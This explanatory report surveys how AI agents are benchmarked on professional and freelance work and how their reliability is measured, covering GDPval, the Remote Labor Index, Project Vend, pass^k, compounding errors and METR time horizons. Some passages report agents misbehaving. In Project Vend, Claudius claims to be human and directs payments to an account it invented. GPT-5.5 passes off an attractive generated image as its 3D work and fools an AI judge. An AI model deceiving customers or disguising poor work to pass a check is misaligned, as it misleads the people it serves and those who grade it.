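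When experts preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's, they still rated GPT-5's as acceptable about half the time. They rated about 29% of the losing work as unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Many of the other faults were cosmetic. Before OpenAI told GPT-5 to check how its files looked, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. With that instruction and a better scaffold, the squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

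Whether a model like this saves time depends on how long the checking takes. OpenAI considered an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole job by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the chance that the draft is good enough, which OpenAI estimated from the model's win rate. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 0.39. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes instead of 404. The model produced its drafts 90 times as fast as a person, but the expert would work only 1.12 times as fast. With these times, a model saves nothing unless at least 28% of its drafts are good enough, and GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. The formula is pessimistic in assuming that the expert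 never repairs a draft, and optimistic in ignoring the cost of a serious mistake that slips through the review.

GDPval's scores also depend on careful instructions. Experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details that people in many jobs have to work out themselves, such as where in the files to find certain data.

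### Whole freelance projects

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that people had already done. They bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on the job platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. One brief asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, work that took the freelancer 60 hours. The average project took 29 hours, and half took 11.5 hours or less (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

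Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeded if at least two of them judged that its work met the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. Partial work earned nothing. Manus came first, completing six projects (2.5%) worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 completed five each and GPT-5 completed four, differences so small that the ranking means very little.

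The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or empty files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The successes included sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

The agents worked under some unfair conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first runs had a one-hour time limit and the agents' computers lacked much of the relevant software. After the organizers extended the limit and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The agents were also at a disadvantage because the projects excluded back-end programming (the parts of a program that users don't see), and coding was what agents did best in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues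 left it out because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web viewer. But the researchers also left out projects that require talking to the client, which CRMArena-Pro suggests would have been even harder.

The paper reports that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this isn't strong evidence that they judged carefully. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The descriptions of the failures are more convincing, since it takes little expertise to reject an empty file.

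### How GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can both be right

The two tests disagree even about the same model.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Median value of a task | $175 | $200 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 71% | 2.5% |

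Brand and Burnham point out that both tests give the agent all the information it needs and neither lets it ask questions, so clearer instructions don't explain the gap. The tasks are worth similar amounts of money, so their value doesn't explain it either.

The length of the projects is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken people, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents did no worse on the long ones. Agents finished some long projects in minutes but still could not do some short ones, such as transcribing music.

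The biggest difference is probably what the agent has to make. To write the medical equipment quote, it reads the client's request, looks up prices, checks some standards online and fills in a spreadsheet. All of this is text and numbers, which it can reread to look for mistakes. To model the earbuds, it has to work out a solid shape from photographs taken at different angles, build that shape in a modeling program, animate it and then watch the animations for anything that looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct this sort of work.

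GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also have different standards of success. GDPval experts judge which of two pieces of work is better, so a mediocre report can tie with another mediocre one. For work to succeed on the Remote Labor Index, evaluators must also believe that a client would accept it.

In late 2025, agents surprisingly often drafted spreadsheets about as well as professionals did, but they could hardly ever deliver a finished animation. GDPval is the more useful test for a manager with analysts to check the drafts, and the Remote Labor Index is more useful for a client hoping to do without a freelance designer. Neither test covers a whole job, because somebody else has already decided what needs doing and collected the files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if agents scored very high on such tests, people would delegate and check more of their work but not be replaced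 entirely.

### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved a great deal on these tests. GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the best GDPval score to 74% by February 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects by July, more than six times the best result of the previous October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the July figure as 16.1%. Newer models have since come out. The best overall results on TheAgentCompany and CRMArena-Pro are also out of date, because both are from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google has since released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

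Agents improved on the Remote Labor Index partly because of better scaffolds. They now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticizes the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety still describes most of the agents' work as below professional standard, and it wouldn't accept any of the three Fable 5 projects it shows as examples.

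The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.3% that people passed. In one project, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem, and AI judges, like the agents they were judging, were bad at operating the software.

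*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, avoids such judgments as far as possible. More than 250 professionals supplied work they had already completed, in 55 fields from law to manufacturing, and programs check most of the agent's files against a hidden reference. One task is to recreate an existing computer game, because a program can compare a copy with the original but couldn't grade a new design.

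The best agent in the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks and none in the hardest group. The news site PYMNTS reported the result under the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), which is accurate only if partial work counts as failure. With partial credit, Codex's average score was 65% on the easiest group, 36% on the middle group and 11% on the hardest. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Lacking specialized knowledge, agents tended to write a quick script instead of using the software a professional would.

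By November 2026, the best agent on the benchmark, running on Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of the tasks and scored 77.4% with partial credit, according to *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project. On the tasks it failed, it earned about 58% of the available credit on average. Some of the rise from June's 24.0% came from the organizers changing the set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on the new set of 122 tasks, and 38.2% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard for an earlier set of 147. But even 38.2% is far above the June score.

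### Claude as a shopkeeper

All these tests give the agent a job and collect the result, but running a shop is ongoing work, and a mistake today can reduce next week's stock. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) presents the experiment as a look at what happens when AI runs things in the real economy.

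The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it was instructed to make a profit by selling popular products it could buy from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack.

Claudius lost money, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Employees talked it into selling them products, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* adds that it gave steep discounts to all its customers and told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

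Claudius's main weakness was that it kept giving customers discounts, which lost the shop money. A benchmark of separate tasks could easily miss this, because giving one customer a discount is often reasonable, and an agent that did so politely might pass a customer-service test. The Decoder concludes that without strict rules, agents are often too friendly and have little business sense.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase of *Project Vend*, which used a newer model (Claude Sonnet 4.0), better software and more formal procedures. Anthropic also added a "CEO" agent to supervise the shopkeeper, after which discounts fell by about 80%, according to CalcSnippets. The shop became profitable, but The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. Because of the other changes, the profit can't be credited to the model alone,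 but it does suggest that a shop run by an agent needs some of the same routine controls as one run by people.

The first phase is especially useful evidence because Anthropic published a failure of its own product. It counted the whole month, including the losses, so there is little reason to suspect that it exaggerated Claudius's performance. But the failure partly served Anthropic's interests, because it made a funny story that drew attention to the company's research and gave the second phase a low baseline to improve on.

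The customers were also unusual. Anthropic describes some of them as "mischievous" employees who goaded the agent into bad deals, whereas ordinary office workers might have just bought their snacks. One shop isn't enough to estimate how often an agent would fail as a shopkeeper, but it did reveal a weakness that Anthropic could work on. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of full retail stores and cafés.

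## Whether an agent succeeds again on the same task

Anthropic's shopkeeper lost money in its first month, but Anthropic ran that month only once, so nobody knows whether the same agent in the same shop would have lost money again. With shorter tasks, researchers can repeat the run, and the result often changes. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice with the same prompts and settings. It completed 88 tasks the first time and 91 the second. On the second attempt, it failed six tasks that it had completed before and completed nine that it had failed, so 15 results changed although the total rose by only three.

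A company that wants to hand over a regular job should care more about the 15 than the three, because an agent that succeeds in a trial on Monday may fail the same job on Tuesday.

### Why two identical runs differ

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one of those tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so an agent should in theory repeat itself exactly.

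In practice it doesn't, because computers round their results. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly different from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that runs a language model processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. In a September 2025 paper quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified these changes in batch size as the main reason that models' outputs vary. The tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

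A single different token can change the rest of an agent's run, because the agent bases each step on everything it has written and seen so far. In a chat, such a change rarely matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent running on the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. In two runs, its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. In one run it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and completed the task.

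An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that a web agent's score depends partly on the state of the websites it visits. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and phrases its requests differently each time.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models from 2025, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Researchers usually run each task only once, so many reported improvements of two or three points may be due to chance. A tester would typically need to run the whole benchmark about nine times with each agent to detect a true improvement of two points, and about 36 times to detect an improvement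 of one point.

Reducing the randomness in a model's output by setting its temperature to 0 didn't make the scores any steadier. It also lowered the success rate of one agent, running on a model called DeepSWE, from 31.4% of tasks at the model's recommended temperature to 20.4%.

### What the average hides

In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of repeated success called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that all k runs at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. As k grows, pass^k falls, whereas pass@k, which requires only one success, rises. If a tester makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

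C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With eight successes in ten runs, for example, the estimated chance of four straight successes is 70/210, or 33%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. Here are three imaginary agents that each succeed in 75% of their runs.

| How the successes are spread | Average | Four straight successes |
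|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 75% of the time | 75% | 32% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed half the time | 75% | 53% |
| Three quarters of the tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 75% | 75% |

The first figure is 0.75^4. The second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^4, where the tasks the agent always completes contribute 0.5 and the uncertain ones only about 0.03. A company could find out which tasks the third agent can't do, give those to people and let the agent do the rest unchecked. It would have to check everything the first agent did.

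Real agents fall somewhere in between. Yao and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version of their paper that the best agent in the original tests, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average. Its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row (pass^8) was about 25%, a bad result for a shop with thousands of customers. But if every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 2%, so even this 2024 agent had a substantial set of tasks that it could do almost every time.

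The pattern was similar for agents running on open coding models from 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found the following.

| Model | Average | At least one success in five | Five straight successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Five runs of Devstral 2 on the same task would all succeed 49% of the time, all fail 24% of the time, and give mixed results 27% of the time. For DeepSWE, the mixed share was 37%.

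Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was steadier still in a test of data-processing tasks reported in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026). It got the same result in all three runs on 93 of the 100 tasks, passing 65 and failing 28. Its average success rate was therefore between 67% and 70%, barely above the 65% it passed all three times. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 got the same result every time on only 78% to 79% of the tasks. But an agent with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass it three times in a row about half the time, so Sonnet would probably fail some of those 65 tasks if it ran them more times.

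Agents were much less consistent on difficult work, even in 2026. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests them on operations research, which uses mathematics to solve planning problems. Claude Code, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 47 of the 107 tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 14 in all three.

### Measuring four parts of reliability

An agent can have a low pass^k because it is erratic or because it is bad at the job. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reliability from skill in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Princeton team, which includes members of the group behind the nine-benchmark leaderboard, studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and settled on four dimensions with twelve measures in total.

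| Dimension | What it covers | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, steps and costs stay the same | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives small changes and faults | Five rewordings of each instruction, altered data formats, and injected tool errors |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is a guide to its success | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
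| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | A language model searches the logs for violations |

The measure closest to this section's question is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, the task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task with p = 0.5 scores 0, because nobody could be less sure of the result. A p of 0.8 gives 0.36, 0.9 gives 0.64, and 1 gives 1. A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, since the formula rewards steadiness and not skill. The three imaginary agents above would score 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

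This measure is rough because it uses only five runs per task. A single failure cuts a task's score from 1 to 0.36. On average, five runs also make an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. A task the agent has an even chance of passing should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because five runs often come out lopsided by chance.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 questions of GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. Six of the 15 entries date from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 at two settings. Five are from 2024 and four from the first five months of 2026, so the study is better evidence about the trend across those years than about 2025's agents alone.

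### Small gains over 24 months

The models became much more accurate over the two years, but the team's overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. No company was clearly ahead.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the latest. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, a pattern the team calls "what but not when". *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers 1,140 runs by six models, seems to contradict the finding about order. Its agents reliably used the same tools in the same order. They varied only in the details they gave each tool, and this variation had no measurable effect on success. The difference is probably due to the kind of task, because an agent answering a GAIA question can search the open web in almost any order, and the 2026 study did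 not test web or coding agents.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. A weak model that fails a task every time also counts as perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the result.

To test robustness, the team had GPT-4o rewrite instructions the way a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, especially on GAIA, and the newest did only modestly better. This fits OpenAI's experience with Operator's concert-hall search, though the vaguer prompt there also left out useful hints. GPT-4o's versions also weren't always equivalent to the originals. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands,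 but the new version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

Nearly all the models coped well with technical faults, such as timeouts and server errors. Agents handled these faults better than casual wording, but the faults were milder than they sound. The testing software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, it then made up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent received an error. If the software worked that way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error.

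*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025), a smaller test, passed the errors straight to the agent. When roughly 15% to 20% of calls had faults, reliability fell by 7.5% with one scaffold and 10% with another. Changes to the instructions lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, but they included irrelevant details and corrections partway through as well as rewording. The test had only 20 tasks and used older models, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that faults can reduce reliability.

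Recent models, particularly Anthropic's, improved most clearly in calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. But a user can't always work out which tasks to check from a well-calibrated agent's confidence. If the office manager's agent gets 90% of orders right and reports 90% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the manager still doesn't know which orders are wrong.

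To help the manager, an agent has to be less confident about the orders it gets wrong than about the ones it gets right. This ability is called discrimination. On GAIA, it didn't noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench, it generally improved, but it started so low that most models' confidence ratings were still about as useful as random numbers. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.7 had even a modest ability to pick out their own failures there.

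Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a serious weakness in an agent that handles money.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The finding of "small improvements" depends partly on how the team built its overall score. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. That is a good reason, but agents clearly improved on safety, so the score misses that improvement. Resistance to faults and to changed data formats makes up two thirds of the robustness score, and most models were already so close to the maximum there that they had little room to improve. Outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the total, the same as taking similar steps each time, which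 matters little to a customer who just wants the right flight.

In a related criticism, a public reviewer of an earlier version on PREreview strongly recommended the paper but wanted guidance on choosing weights for different uses, and asked whether some measures overlap so much that the score counts them twice. According to a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper*, the team chose its measures before running the experiments, so it didn't pick them to suit the result. The separate findings are still more informative than the overall score. A bank should look first at the wrong refunds, and a company with an employee checking every result should look at discrimination.

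The evidence is also narrow. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points. Neither benchmark covers work on large software projects, where agents were most useful in 2025. The team used one scaffold per benchmark, and a scaffold that made the agent check its work might well improve consistency without changing the model. But the team also set the temperature to 0 wherever it could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

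The conference version credits four readers with finding a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the consistency figures in that preprint, and in articles based on it, are best ignored. The conference version covers more recent models and a longer period, and still finds that consistency is low.

### Would enough capability make agents reliable?

The strongest objection to this approach is that reliability may not need separate attention, because an agent that is good enough will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect agent, which would succeed every time and could be certain of it. But they say agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, they argue, two agents with the same success rate can still differ in how predictable their failures are.

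By their own formula, an agent with an average success rate of 75% can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.25 to 1, depending on how its failures are spread. At an average of 99%, its consistency can't fall below 0.96. The disagreement is therefore about how high the success rate must be before the pattern of failures stops mattering.

In their post, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. The threshold for everyday work is surely lower. At 99%, ten of the office manager's 1,000 orders would be wrong, which a company could accept for printer paper but not for medicine.

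More capable models seemed somewhat more consistent in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent than GPT-4o, and Devstral 2 more than DeepSWE. But these are single comparisons, and across the 15 models the Princeton team tested, reliability grew far more slowly than accuracy.

Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress isn't necessarily slow. Rabanser and colleagues concede in the same post that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend in their first version continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, so getting from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess from engineers' experience with other machines, but they haven't tested it on agents.

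## Whether errors add up over long tasks

Most of the tasks in those repeated tests were fairly short. In 2025, skeptics argued that agents would do much worse on long ones, because every extra step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't repair a mistake, it completes n steps with probability

p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Even at 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step task just 37% of the time.

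Marcus made this argument in words in August 2025, writing that an unreliable system's errors eventually cause it problems. He cited a test in which AI models tracked account balances through a year of real business data, and their errors tended to compound. Bookkeeping suits the argument well because a wrong balance in January makes February's wrong too. The mathematical version is older. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) trace its assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who described language models of the current type as "doomed" on a slide.

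Marcus also argued that language models lack the understanding a reliable agent needs. In his view, they have no concept of what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry, so whether they do such things depends on what they happen to imitate. He doubted that language models would ever be an adequate basis for agents and recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and a model of the world.

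These two arguments need separate tests. The multiplication applies to any worker, human or AI, who makes mistakes, whatever the cause. But if Marcus is right about understanding, agents should also make strange blunders on short tasks, and better language models shouldn't prevent them.

### What the multiplication assumes

The formula treats all steps as equally difficult. If difficulty varies, an agent that gets 95% of steps right on average can complete more or less than 36% of its tasks. For example, if 18 of the 20 steps are trivial and the agent has an even chance on each of the other two, it completes the task only 25% of the time. If it instead makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 90% of the steps right on the other half, it completes 56% of all its tasks.

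The formula also treats steps as independent. If mistakes cluster in a few bad runs, more of the other runs finish without any.

The most important assumption behind the claim that errors add up is that the agent can't recover from them. A coding agent that misspells a command gets an error message and can try again. If it fixes 80% of its mistakes, a 5% error rate leaves 1% of steps wrong, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

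Agents were getting better at recovering from their mistakes before 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. But an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices, and some mistakes, such as misreading a gluten label, produce no error message. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

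### Adding numbers for hundreds of steps

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge.

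Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of getting every answer right through turn 15. The models also became less accurate as they went on, so assuming the same accuracy at every step would have been too optimistic.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so earlier mistakes make another mistake more likely. Very large models had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the record was correct, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

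Self-conditioning makes it harder for an agent to recover from errors. It can't affect a run that has had no errors yet, but it makes a small error more likely to lead to more errors. The researchers also found it on more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

Language models can overcome this weakness, though. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct results may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that these models don't have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work through each turn afresh.

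The researchers then had leading models add up many numbers in a single turn, and measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

The skeptics' formula also explains why such improvements matter. Solving it for the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s gives

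H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If an agent must have a 50% chance of finishing a task, the longest task it can take on is about 14 steps when it gets each step right 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely raises the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues say success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for success on real long tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans. The test also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, so it is harsher than much real work. An agent with a terminal could avoid the problem by writing a one-line program to add the numbers.

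### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a much longer sequence. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

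MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. If such a model makes one error per thousand steps, its chance of completing a perfect million-step run by itself is effectively zero. The researchers made the run possible by taking over several jobs that an agent normally does.

The researchers had each call to the model make a single move. To avoid confusing the model with a long history, they gave it only a correct strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more often wrong.

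If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing all million moves without an error is about 99.9%.

This calculation holds only if the errors are independent, since voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In two test runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, GPT-4.1-mini got no step wrong in both. In the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped with these moves.

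MAKER shows that a system built from an unreliable language model can complete long tasks if it repairs errors along the way, much as engineers build dependable computer networks from connections that lose data. But most office work doesn't come with a known strategy, and people can't always divide it into small steps with one right answer each. Two good drafts of a sales quote won't match word for word, so software can't choose a draft just by counting identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between having insights and executing a plan, and acknowledge that they tested only execution. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into small steps.

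Their result also does little to answer Marcus's argument from understanding. The people supplied the strategy, and ordinary software kept the model on track.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting steps doesn't work well for real tasks, because nobody can say how many steps it takes to fix a bug. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a person, a method Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025.

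The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times as fast.

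METR then timed skilled professionals as they attempted the tasks. It set the length of each task as the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if no one succeeded. Next, each agent attempted every task about eight times, and a program graded the attempts.

Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives a success rate of

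1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works, so it can't be compared with the 30 hours that Anthropic advertised for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the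 rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks and new testing software. The table gives the 50% horizons of some 2025 models before and after.

| Model | First estimate | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

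These values are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was originally 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the new tasks narrowed it only to about 3 to 12 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. Still, the intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 don't overlap, so agents could almost certainly do considerably longer tasks in November 2025 than in February.

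### A half-life for agents

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, with minutes measured in human time. If that failure rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

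This is the skeptics' p^n with very small steps. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Its 50% horizon is the length at which e^(−λt) = 0.5, or t = ln(2)/λ. For any other success rate q, the horizon is −ln(q)/λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

horizon at q = (50% horizon) × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the tasks it can complete 80% of the time are 0.322 times as long as those it can complete half the time. For 99% reliability the figure is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of nearly five hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

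METR also reported 80% horizons, so the first multiplier can be checked. Ord's paper gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for the other two models in minutes and hours.

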